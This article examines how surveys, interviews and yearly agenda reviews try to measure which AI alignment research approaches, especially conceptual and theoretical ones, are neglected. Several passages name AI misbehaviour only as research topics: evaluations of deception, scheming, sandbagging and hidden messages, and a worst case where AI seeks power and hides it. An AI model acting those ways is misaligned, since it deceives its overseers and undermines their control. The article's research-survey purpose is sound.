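# Surveys of alignment researchers on which research approaches are neglected

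## What does it mean to call a research approach neglected, and how can one find out?

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Researchers disagree about which lines of work deserve more people and money. Since 2023, several groups have tried to find out which get too little by polling researchers, interviewing them, or compiling lists of active projects. Much of the disagreement concerns work with few or no experiments, such as clarifying concepts and proving theorems. Whether that work is neglected depends a good deal on how one defines "neglected."

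### Empirical, conceptual and theoretical work

Empirical researchers run experiments on AI models. In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) on code with security holes and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can repeat the experiment and see what happens when they change the training data.

Conceptual research clarifies concepts, problems and arguments, mostly without experiments or proofs. For example, in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings of "alignment": that a system reliably does its task, that its use does not worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. They argue that these aims can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation,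 but it also makes the model more competent, which is unwelcome to someone who fears a competent model with bad goals. They reply to the objection that such a claim needs data by arguing that nobody can measure a trade-off between two aims before distinguishing them.

Theoretical research builds formal models and proves results about them. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) studied how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Their work is part of agent foundations, the conceptual and theoretical study of agents, goals and rational choice as a basis for alignment.

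Other writers divide research differently. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a spectrum from empirical to theoretical and puts conceptual and mathematical work together at the theoretical end. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can check it. Carlsmith groups mathematics with the experimental sciences because its methods of checking are strong, and counts research as conceptual if people can check it only by thinking and arguing about it. Yet Carlsmith lists the Garrabrant paper as conceptual. This makes some sense, because a referee can check the proofs, but no proof settles whether the formal model captures anything that matters for alignment. The same paper can therefore count as theoretical in one tally and conceptual in another.

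The line between conceptual and empirical work also moves over time. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI systems that they could once only discuss. So if the conceptual category shrinks, researchers may have abandoned the work, or it may have succeeded and become empirical.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an approach neglected may be claiming any of the following:

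1. It is thinly staffed: few people work on it.
2. It is under-resourced: fewer people work on it than its value warrants.
3. It is underrated: researchers think less of it than it deserves.
4. It is unexplored: nobody, or hardly anybody, has thought of it yet.

An argument from June 2026 shows how easily these claims are confused. The forum post *PSA* (2026), titled "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment", claimed that very few people work on aligning AI systems far more capable than humans, though its two authors added that they were not calling the situation bad. One reply disputed the head count, estimating that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study and improve the alignment of existing models. The same reply agreed that machine learning researchers, policy makers and effective altruists underrate foundational work,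 which is a claim about opinion rather than staffing. Neither side had yet said how many people could usefully do the work.

Head counts can also support opposite complaints. An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people advancing machine learning, and complained that many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to actual models.

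Some researchers use "neglected" to mean "unexplored". Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a yearly list of alignment projects, describes an agenda with the equivalent of about 15 people working full time. Its members look for good ideas that others have overlooked. These ideas are empirical, so "neglected" doesn't mean "theoretical" here.

People who use "neglected" to mean "under-resourced" still need a benchmark. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show concern for all sentient beings, put the statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community" to forum users and a panel of 14 researchers. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports that, of the 15 statements, this one divided forum users the most. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention the issue gets with its moral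 stakes. Those who disagreed tended to compare that attention with what the general public thinks and found it high, so both groups could have accepted the same facts about who works on what.

Popularity is a poor guide to whether an approach is neglected. In an invented field of 100 researchers, five find approach A promising, and all five work on it. The problem is small and a sixth person would only repeat what the others do, so A is unpopular but has all the people it needs. Eighty find approach B promising, but only four work on it, because conferences reject the papers and no laboratory hires for it. There is useful work for thirty, so B is popular but under-resourced. Eighty also find approach C promising, and sixty already work on it, about as many as it can use. A poll about promise would give B and C the same score, even though only B needs many more people.

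Something like B's predicament occurs in practice. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, argued that machine learning conferences almost never published conceptual alignment work, and that experimental work also had the advantage of using skills that universities teach. That was five years ago, and the paper by Jha and colleagues shows that conceptual work can now sometimes be published at these conferences. But in general, people can respect a line of work and still have good career reasons to do something else.

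### A formula for the value of an extra dollar

Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have a standard way of making "under-resourced" precise. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. It has three factors:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
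- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, because "% of the problem solved" cancels between the first and second factors, and "% increase in resources" cancels between the second and third. The same calculation works with extra people instead of dollars. The framework began as a tool for comparing whole causes, such as global health and factory farming, but 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends the same steps for comparing projects within one area.

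As a made-up example, suppose one alignment approach receives $50 million a year, another receives $2 million, and a donor has $100,000 to give.

| | Large approach | Small approach |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 100 units | 50 units |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $100,000 | 0.2% | 5% |
| Good done by the extra $100,000 | 0.4 units | 2.5 units |

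The last row is the product of the three above it (100 × 0.02 × 0.2 and 50 × 0.01 × 5). Per dollar, the large approach yields 0.000004 units of good and the small one 0.000025. The money does about six times as much good in the small approach, even though that approach is half as important and half as tractable. But if the small problem is much harder than the donor thought, so that 1% more resources solves only 0.001% of it, the same gift does 0.25 units of good there. The large approach is then the better choice, although the staffing hasn't changed.

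The formula's third factor, neglectedness, measures only how few resources an approach already gets. To learn whether the approach is under-resourced, one has to compare the product of all three factors with the product for other approaches. Effective altruists use the word "neglectedness" in both senses. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines it as the good that one additional person would do, which is the product of all three factors.

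Existing resources are usually thought to matter because returns diminish as people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* holds that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same additional amount of the problem. In that case, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the dollars already there. If both approaches were equally important and tractable, a dollar would do 25 times as much in the $2 million approach as in the $50 million one.

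The assumption is weakest at very small scales, where it matters most for conceptual and theoretical work. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at those scales. Some theoretical agendas have only a handful of people, for whom a first colleague to argue with could be worth more than a fifth. The formula also gives no answer for approaches that nobody works on, because the percentage increase is then infinite. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

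A second condition is harder to check. Having few researchers is a good sign only if an area is, as 80,000 Hours puts it, "being neglected for bad reasons". For example, few institutes work on preventing ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard, which is a good reason. The replies to *PSA* disagree about whether theoretical alignment is neglected for good reasons. One commenter attributed its slump to the success of large language models, which companies built by trial and error without a theory of intelligence; perhaps alignment will progress the same way. Another replied that trial and error is not an option with a system that could kill everyone on the first failure, so theory is worth trying even if it probably won't work. If the first commenter is right, researchers left for a good reason. A survey can show how many researchers hold each view, but not which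 view is correct.

How neglected an approach looks also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, and that a motivated person can exploit this. "Agent foundations" will look more neglected than "theory", and "theory" more neglected than "research on how AI systems generalise", even if no one changes what they work on.

### What polls, interviews and reviews can show

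Polling researchers on how promising each approach is shows which ones they rate low, but judging whether those ratings are too low would take an independent measure of merit. A poll can also include direct questions about unexplored approaches. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* includes an item on how well current agendas cover the space of plausible approaches. No known survey has had alignment researchers rate how neglected each research approach is.

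Questions about where more resources should go come closest to measuring neglect, but they are easy to misread. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin". A commenter guessed that some respondents thought they could favour more resources for every risk, while others assumed a fixed budget in which more for one area meant less for another. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), CaML tried to prevent a related confusion by telling voters that one question was about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall.

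Interviews are better at finding reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts because many ideas in the field "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". An interviewer can ask what a person means by "neglected", and whether few people work on an approach because it is hopeless or because it is hard to publish. But 17 interviews cannot establish how common an opinion is, and general questions about strategy may never bring up a particular line of theory.

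In an agenda review, a reviewer lists the active research agendas (lines of work with shared aims or methods) and estimates how many people work on each, as Gavin and collaborators did in the first Shallow Review. This is the only one of the three methods that provides the quantity used for neglectedness in the formula, but it doesn't estimate importance or tractability.

Counting papers seems a more objective way to find neglected approaches, but the result depends on which venues are included. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds 72% of them in three areas: interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) and alignment training. The papers all come from machine learning, language-processing and ethics venues, with most from machine learning. If adamShimi was roughly right about what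 those venues accept, such a count will miss much of the conceptual work, which often appears as forum posts.

### The efforts from 2023 to 2026

The forerunner of these efforts was a series of yearly reviews by an author who writes as Larks. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, itself an early overview with team sizes, lists Larks's *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* among its predecessors. From 2016 to 2021 Larks read the year's research and judged each organisation's output against its budget, to help donors choose. That gives a sense of what an organisation's average dollar achieved, whereas a claim that an approach is under-resourced concerns the next dollar. The later efforts mostly ask about research directions instead of charities:

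- 2023: the first Shallow Review, a list of active research agendas with staffing estimates.
- May 2024: *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 interviews with AI safety experts.
- 2024: AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers.
- 2024: the second Shallow Review, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues, in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.
- 2025: a survey of specialists on research priorities by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).
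- 2025: the third Shallow Review.
- February 2026: the survey of AI safety leaders, with 59 respondents.
- June 2026: *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), CaML's first round of polls; the second round, with the researcher panel, followed.
- July 2026: Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a consensus report.
- November 2026: the count of safety papers in *Whose Safety?*

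## What do the yearly agenda reviews show about conceptual and theoretical work?

The three Shallow Reviews, the yearly lists of alignment agendas, came out in November 2023, December 2024 and December 2025. The second and third estimate that about 14 to 85 full-time researchers work on alignment theory. For evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and tend to do) and for interpretability, the low ends of the estimates are above 100 each in 2024 and above 350 each in 2025. Theory is therefore thinly staffed, but it is much harder to tell whether it is growing or shrinking, because the estimates are rough and the reviewers change their categories every year.

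### How the reviewers make the lists

The reviewers call their work shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the research they cover and spend little time on each entry. Technicalities and colleagues spent about an hour per entry in 2024, and the team spent about two hours per entry for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). A typical entry covers one research agenda and gives its aim, how success would make AI safer, some of the people involved, known critiques, funders, the year's publications, and an estimate of staffing in full-time equivalents (two people working half-time make one).

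The first edition had about 200 links to papers, posts and projects, and AE Studio later borrowed its categories for a survey. For the second edition, the reviewers started from that list, set aside agendas with no public output during the year, and added new ones by searching conferences and the preprint server arXiv. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and read the top 100 by votes and novelty. They decided what to include by "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them. A few outside readers commented on the draft. Donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund paid for the work, and the foundation Open Philanthropy added to the budget.

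The third edition was a much larger operation:

1. The team gathered over 3,000 candidate links. The sources included every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and all posts about AI on LessWrong, a larger forum connected to it.
2. They drafted a list of agendas from the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the first papers they found. They also had an AI model try to improve the categories, but the results weren't very good.
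3. Language models filtered out irrelevant links and assigned the rest to agendas. This missed things, so people went through the filtered links by hand and reclassified them.
4. Team members divided up about 70 agendas, splitting and merging many of them as they went.
5. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft of about 80 pages. The team then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew best.

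Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded this edition and also funds many of the agendas on the list. The reviewers use only public information and leave out policy and governance work. Neither edition explains how the reviewers arrived at the staffing estimates, which matter most for judging neglect.

The 2025 review also exists as a website, where *Methodology* describes the procedure. When a reader offered to help with future editions, one of the reviewers replied that they were thinking of making the list "real-time rather than annual". No live version or 2026 edition is known as of early December 2026, though the 2025 edition didn't appear until mid-December 2025.

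### Theory in the 2024 review

Theory is one of six top-level headings in the 2024 list. It includes eleven agendas on agents, corrigibility (getting AI systems to accept correction and shutdown) and how AI systems represent the world, plus a separate group on cooperation. In the learning-theoretic agenda, for instance, Vanessa Kosoy and a few others are trying to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants formal explanations of how a neural network behaves, to predict when an unfamiliar input will make it misbehave.

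Three of the eleven entries have exact staffing figures: 3 FTE for the learning-theoretic agenda, 2 for Dovetail (a group formalising ideas such as "agency"), and 0.5 for a project on the boundary between an agent and its environment. The other eight are each estimated at 1–10 FTE, so the eleven total 13.5 to 85.5. The cooperation group would add 21 to 110, but much of that work is on including more people's values or on game theory between AI systems.

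The true total for the eleven is probably nearer the bottom of the range. At first, technicalities and colleagues also put Dovetail at 1–10, but they changed it to 2 after its founder, Alex Altair, commented that this was the right average for the year. If the other 1–10 entries are similar, the total is about 20. But small projects are the easiest to count exactly, so the three exact figures may not be typical.

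The 2024 reviewers also collected public funding announcements for 2023 and 2024. Five of the eleven theory entries have a figure, and these total about $2.5 million, including $1.7 million for ARC and $60,000 for Dovetail. By comparison, the entry on control, which covers ways of using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, lists about $6.4 million for an estimated 9 full-time equivalents. Many entries have no figure, so the totals are incomplete for every area. Arb Research stopped collecting these figures in 2025.

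The best-known team to become inactive in 2024 was the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues did their work on unproved mathematical statements. The reviewers put the team in their "Graveyard" of inactive projects and described MIRI as a policy organisation, but added that some of the people "continue to work on alignment elsewhere". The field lost an institution and stable jobs, but fewer researchers than the heading suggests. Garrabrant, for example, has a paper in the 2025 list under natural abstractions.

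In the 2024 edition's editorial, the reviewers say that the turn from alignment to control they had noticed in 2023 seemed to have continued, but they give no overall verdict on theory. They describe shard theory, which models an agent's motives as a set of competing influences, as having become "more of an empirical ML agenda", but still list it under theory. They list Simplex, a group that applies a mathematical theory of prediction to neural networks, under interpretability, although they classify its approach as partly mathematical. A count of the entries under the theory heading would therefore include some empirical work and miss some theory listed elsewhere.

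In the 2024 list, the reviewers guessed how hard alignment would have to be for each agenda to matter, which bears on whether the field has too few theorists. They assigned five of the eleven theory agendas to the worst case, in which AI systems may, for example, seek power and hide it from the start. Five more went to a middle category called "pessimistic", and only shard theory was "optimistic". They also marked ordinary post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant) as optimistic. If these guesses are right, a person's view of how many theorists the field needs should depend heavily on how hard they expect alignment to be, and someone who expects it to be easy may think 20 are enough.

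### Theory in the 2025 review

In 2025 the reviewers reorganised the list, making the entries "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Theory, corrigibility and ontology identification (working out what concepts an AI system uses and how they relate to ours) now have nine entries between them:

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated FTE | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Formalise agency, optimisation, decisions and concepts | none given | 10 |
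| Tiling agents | Keep a system's goals intact when it modifies itself | 1–10 | 4 |
| High-actuation spaces | Infer a system's goals whatever kind of computer it runs on | 1–10 | 7 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works given enough data, training and capacity | 5–10 | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain a network formally and predict rare, extreme behaviour | 1–10 | 5 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove when powerful systems seek power or accept shutdown | 1–10 | 10 |
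| Other corrigibility | Find out what stops systems from accepting correction, and design warning signs | 1–10 | 9 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and how to translate between them | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents, human and artificial | 3 | 6 |

The eight entries with estimates add up to 14–73 FTE. This looks similar to the 2024 total, but it leaves out the most central entry, agent foundations, which has no estimate. That entry lists eight people, including the five behind Dovetail, which came to only 2 FTE the year before. The list is also incomplete, since it omits Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote four of the ten agent foundations outputs.

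Several theory entries from 2024 are missing in 2025, but most of that work appears elsewhere in the list. Hierarchical agency, the study of agents made up of smaller agents, had its own entry under theory. In 2025, writing on it by Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo is in a new section called "Multi-agent first". Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey, who used causal models to study agents' incentives, have papers under capability evaluations and control. A paper on gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns to chosen parts of the network, moved from shard theory to unlearning. Two small agendas disappear entirely: a proposal for having an AI system work out its own objective, and the half-time project on boundaries. Neither is in the 2025 Graveyard or among the projects without public output.

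Newcomers to theoretical work include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which accounts for much of the work on asymptotic guarantees, at an estimated 5–10 full-time equivalents. That is a large number for theoretical work, though small for an institute of this kind. The 2025 review's Graveyard lists no theoretical agendas.

How the new multi-agent section is classified has a large effect on any count of conceptual work. The section has six entries, 40–65 FTE and 62 outputs. Only one entry has "theory" in its name, but most of the section consists of proposals about what AI systems should be aligned to and whether the individual system is the right thing to align. Counting every entry except the one on tools as conceptual or theoretical raises the total from 14–73 FTE to 44–123, and from 65 outputs to 115, without anyone changing jobs.

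Arb Research gave no overall judgement on whether theory is rising or declining. The 2025 editorial became a separate essay of about 6,000 words, mostly about AI capabilities and the safety of current models, with no section on theory. The review comes closest to a judgement in its closing quotation from Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations and tiling agents. Demski describes researchers drifting apart for a decade, then recently feeling that they had reached "a shared space" with colleagues such as Garrabrant. This is encouraging about the quality of the work, but Demski is describing a small circle and doesn't say how many people are in it.

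### Staffing compared with other areas

The following table adds up the reviewers' estimates for each area. A plus sign means that at least one estimate has no upper limit.

| Area | FTE in 2024 | FTE in 2025 | Outputs listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, corrigibility and ontology | 13.5–85.5 | 14–73, without agent foundations | 65 |
| Evaluations, including red-teaming | 110–150+ | 361–690+ | 183 |
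| Interpretability | 129–286+ | 384–934 | 202 |
| Iterative alignment, mainly post-training | 1,000+ | 500+ | 43 |

Interpretability had 27 times as many people as theory in 2025 by the low totals and 13 times as many by the high totals. Even interpretability's lowest total is about five times theory's highest.

These sums exaggerate the gap somewhat, because people who work on several agendas may be counted more than once. The 2025 entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 FTE, so the total may include one group twice. Theory has overlaps too, since Demski and John Wentworth each appear in two entries, but the larger areas have more entries and so more room for double counting.

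The number of entries also explains much of the apparent growth in evaluations. In 2024, the reviewers estimated staffing for two entries, one on capability and safety evaluations and one on red-teaming. In 2025, they did so for twelve, including separate entries for deception, scheming, sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test) and hidden messages. One researcher could easily belong to four of these. Evaluations surely did grow, and Arb Research gave them their own top-level section because there was so much to list. But the estimates, which rose from at least 110 FTE to at least 361 in one year, are not reliable evidence of growth that large.

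The estimates are loose. The one for post-training fell from over 1,000 FTE to over 500 "in some sense", but it's very unlikely that AI companies halved their post-training teams in 2025. More likely, the reviewers changed which work they counted as safety-relevant, or just guessed again. The change of 12 or 13 FTE at the top of theory's range is even weaker evidence of a real change in staffing.

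### What the 65 outputs measure

The 2025 entries also give the number of outputs, mostly papers and forum posts. A recount confirms the table's totals of 30 for theory, 19 for corrigibility and 16 for ontology identification. Together, these 65 outputs make up 8% of the 826 in the whole review, including those listed separately for the big AI companies. Evaluations make up 22% and interpretability 24%.

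Measured by outputs, interpretability is only about three times as large as theory, a much smaller gap than in staffing. Post-training has fewer outputs than theory, with 43 from more than 500 people, presumably mainly because post-training teams build products and publish little of their work, while a theorist's job is largely to write. Estimating effort from outputs would therefore make post-training, the field's largest activity, look like one of its most neglected.

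The outputs are also very unequal. One output listed under the learning-theoretic agenda is a LessWrong category page collecting many posts on the subject. Agent foundations includes a retrospective on a fellowship programme, and capability evaluations includes a funder's $40 million call for proposals, which is not itself a research result. Each counts as one output, the same as a proof that took a year or a benchmark with dozens of authors.

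The review counts many works more than once. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automatically auditing AI models, appears four times: once under Anthropic, once under capability evaluations and twice under red-teaming. At least ten of the 183 outputs under evaluations repeat something already in that section. Two of the four theory outputs under asymptotic guarantees also appear in other sections, because they concern debate (having AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge) or the supervision of stronger AI systems. The reviewers allow this duplication because a paper can belong to several agendas. It makes papers easier to find, but it also makes the list less useful for calculating each agenda's share of the work.

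These counts don't measure the value of the work. One good definition might turn out to be useless, or it might matter more than forty papers on sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool with 44 outputs on the list. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues warned that their list was "an exercise in quantity" and that activity is not the same as progress.

### Fabricated titles

A commenter writing on behalf of AE Studio, the company behind the agenda called "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach", soon pointed out that the titles of all three outputs in the agenda's entry in the 2025 list were invented. One was "Learning Representations of Alignment". The links did lead to real work by AE Studio. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with an obvious placeholder for a web address. The commenter suspected a language model and wondered how many other entries had the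 same problem.

The reviewers corrected the entry, apparently without replying to the comment. Shallow Review now lists the three real papers and no longer includes the critique. When another reader asked how much of the review AI had written, the team said they had written all of it themselves and pointed to their description of how they used language models. According to *Methodology*, they gave the models one simple task at a time, such as extracting titles and authors, and closely watched the results. Errors in extraction could explain why real links had false titles, but they are unlikely to explain the invented critique.

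Like the AE Studio entry, the entry on synthetic data contains errors. It misattributes two papers. The review credits a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. It also gives two different first authors for a paper on eliciting models' abilities without human labels.

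The errors have little effect on the output counts. AE Studio's count was three both before and after the correction. The errors matter more for the names, and for trust in entries that nobody from the agenda has checked. AE Studio could spot the fabrications at once because they concerned its own work. Fewer people would notice errors in a scattered area such as "other corrigibility", where the entry lists one person.

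### Why 800 links don't mean the field quadrupled

The number of links in the reviews rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research gives two reasons: "We looked harder and the field has grown." The same team roughly estimates that the field grows by 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have grown to about 290 by 2025, and even at 50% a year there would be only 450.

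So most of the increase must come from changes to the search and the format. In 2025 the reviewers spent twice as long on each entry, searched systematically for words such as "alignment", and went through all posts about AI on LessWrong. They also added sections. One of these covers the AI companies and lists 54 outputs, some of which also appear in other sections.

A more thorough search adds more papers in some areas than in others. A keyword search finds many papers by academics with no connection to the forums, and most of these papers are about language models. In 2024 the reviewers were already looking for such work, which they described as hard to find. Theorists who post on the Alignment Forum were easy to find from the start. A better search could therefore lower theory's share of the links even if the number of theorists stayed the same or rose.

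### Work that is hard to see

The reviews' most important limitation for conceptual research is that they mostly miss early-stage work that outsiders can't easily make sense of. The reviewers say they try to include it, "but in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems". By legible problems, they mean problems on which one can already write a paper. They also acknowledge in the 2024 edition that the format leaves out exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto".

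The Shallow Reviews have a different bias from *Whose Safety?*, which counted papers from selected academic venues. They include forum posts and count a short post as much as a conference paper, so conceptual researchers who post often may be overrepresented in the output counts. The reviews mostly leave out private documents and chat groups, so they miss people who share their ideas there, as well as those who haven't published yet.

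Conceptual work is especially likely to spend a long time in that state, since much of it consists of turning a vague worry into a problem that someone could write a paper about. In 2024, the reviewers described Dovetail's output as "mostly exposition but it's early days". Two people had worked for a year and had almost no countable output. A commenter on the same edition, who was working on the foundations of game theory without funding, said the project hadn't been discussed much yet and asked for it to be added to the spreadsheet. Even established researchers can be left out by accident. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts in the hope of building something similar into AI, was in the 2023 review but not in the first version of the 2024 one. The reviewers restored the entry after Byrnes mentioned this in a comment. An agenda with only one person is easy to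 overlook, and *Methodology* accordingly warns that a missing paper or researcher is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

Conceptual work that has turned empirical is also hard to see. Some shard theorists went on to develop methods for changing models. The 2025 list includes those methods under unlearning and activation engineering (steering a model by changing its internal signals), with no mention of their origins in theory.

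This suggests that the reviews undercount conceptual and theoretical researchers, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between them and interpretability researchers. Even the lowest 2025 total for interpretability exceeds the highest estimate for theorists by about 300. The reviews could easily miss a few dozen people thinking privately about agents, but 300 would need salaries, and some of them would presumably have posted some work.

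## What did the 2024 AE Studio survey find?

In early 2024, about 125 alignment researchers told AE Studio how promising they found several groups of research directions. They rated theory least promising and doubted that existing agendas cover the plausible approaches to alignment well. AE Studio, a software and consulting company with a research programme of "neglected approaches", took these answers as a reason to do more of that research. That may be right, but the answers are also consistent with theory already getting as much attention as it deserves.

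### What AE Studio asked

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through forum posts. *Survey for alignment researchers!*, posted on LessWrong in February 2024, linked to an anonymous form and promised $40 for each alignment researcher who completed it, to go to an AI safety organisation the respondent chose from a list. The company later defined eligible respondents as alignment researchers with current grant funding. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists and published the results of both surveys in May 2024 in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

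Much of the survey was about the respondents rather than research directions. They answered questions about their background, then completed standard psychological questionnaires on personality, moral values, self-control and attitudes to risk. AE Studio hoped that the temperament of alignment researchers would help explain which promising directions they neglect.

The last part consisted of Likert items, which are statements that respondents rate on a fixed scale, here five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each statement appeared in two versions, one beginning "I think" and the other asking what the respondent thought the community as a whole believes. AE Studio could compare the two sets of answers to check whether researchers know their colleagues' opinions.

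For research directions, respondents rated how promising each one was. AE Studio took the groups from the 2023 Shallow Review:

- evaluations and interpretability, which aim to understand existing models
- methods for controlling a model's behaviour, such as removing deception, fine-tuning, and making its goals robust
- "make the AI solve it", which means using AI systems to help align other AI systems
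- theory, including corrigibility and AI designs that come with a proof of safety

Conceptual research had no group of its own. A respondent who valued clarifying concepts but cared little for proofs could express this only through a rating of theory, if at all.

### How the scoring works

AE Studio converted each rating into points, from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising", and added them up. Here is an invented example with ten respondents and two directions:

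| Rating | Points | People choosing it for X | People choosing it for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very promising | +2 | 5 | 0 |
| Somewhat promising | +1 | 1 | 7 |
| Middle option | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Somewhat unpromising | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Very unpromising | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **7** |

X has five enthusiasts and two firm opponents, while nobody feels strongly about Y, yet both score 7 out of a possible 20. The score therefore leaves out information that matters for judging neglect. If theory resembled X, it might have plenty of willing researchers who can't find jobs, whereas if it resembled Y, more jobs might not attract anyone.

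Theory's last place shows that researchers prefer the alternatives, but not that they think theory is a waste of time, because an option can rank last and still be rated positively. In the parallel survey, effective altruists ranked AI risk and other existential risks below global health and animal welfare, and AE Studio described their views of such causes as lukewarm. But they gave those risks an average rating of 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5, well above the midpoint.

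### What the researchers answered

Evaluations and interpretability came first, followed by methods for controlling behaviour, "make the AI solve it", and then theory. Respondents predicted this order accurately, which AE Studio found impressive.

The accurate predictions count against the idea that theory has low standing because researchers who privately like it keep quiet, believing their colleagues look down on it. If that were true, theory's actual score would have been clearly higher than its predicted score, and AE Studio reports no such gap.

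Respondents probably knew how unpopular theory is, although people often assume that others think as they do. If every respondent had repeated their own ratings as predictions, the two sets would have matched perfectly even if nobody knew their colleagues' views. But on other questions, respondents' predictions differed from their own views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) within five years, yet they predicted that their colleagues would. They also predicted that the community would see advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible, when about 65% disagreed with that statement.

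It is less clear what respondents were rating. A commenter from MATS, a training programme whose applicants had similar preferences, gave agent foundations and cooperative AI as examples of theory, but noted that some cooperative AI research is mainly empirical. A respondent who liked agent foundations but thought provably safe AI was hopeless would have had to give both the same rating.

Two other items asked about the state of the field. According to AE Studio, fewer than one in ten researchers believed that alignment would be solved before AGI. That would be at most 12 of the 125. The rest were not necessarily all pessimists, because the scale had a middle option. Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they had predicted their colleagues would be. The two results are consistent, since a researcher can expect significant progress without expecting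 a solution.

On the second item, respondents generally did not think that current research covers the range of plausible approaches well. The text of the write-up gives no figures for how many disagreed or how strongly.

### From poor coverage to neglected approaches

AE Studio argues that if researchers don't think the field is on track and think its agendas leave much of the space uncovered, people should look for additional approaches. It suspects that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress, and describes them as "something of a local optimum", meaning that researchers may have to accept worse results for a while before they can reach better ones. This explanation for their popularity might be true, but it is a guess, because the reported results don't cover why respondents preferred these areas.

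The "on track" item gives the argument little support. A researcher who thinks interpretability will solve alignment in 15 years, but expects AGI in eight, would say the field isn't on track. That researcher would want more time, or more people working on interpretability. Many respondents may have reasoned this way, since over 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio itself notes that this fits naturally with the belief that the field is behind.

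The coverage item is more relevant, but it concerns how many approaches researchers have tried, not how good the remaining ones are. Suppose 20 of 100 plausible approaches have active agendas. Coverage is equally poor however likely each approach is to succeed, but where people should work depends on those odds. If the 20 account for 90% of the total chance of success, most people should stay where they are. If all 100 are equally likely to succeed, the other 80 account for 80% of the chance, and it would be foolish to ignore them.

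Even if the field should explore more, the answers don't easily support the view that it undervalues theory and that more theorists would fill much of the gap. As a group, the respondents who complained about coverage also put theory last. If most of them thought the field lacked theory, they would presumably have rated it higher. Still, a minority who support theory might have been especially unhappy about coverage, and group totals would hide this.

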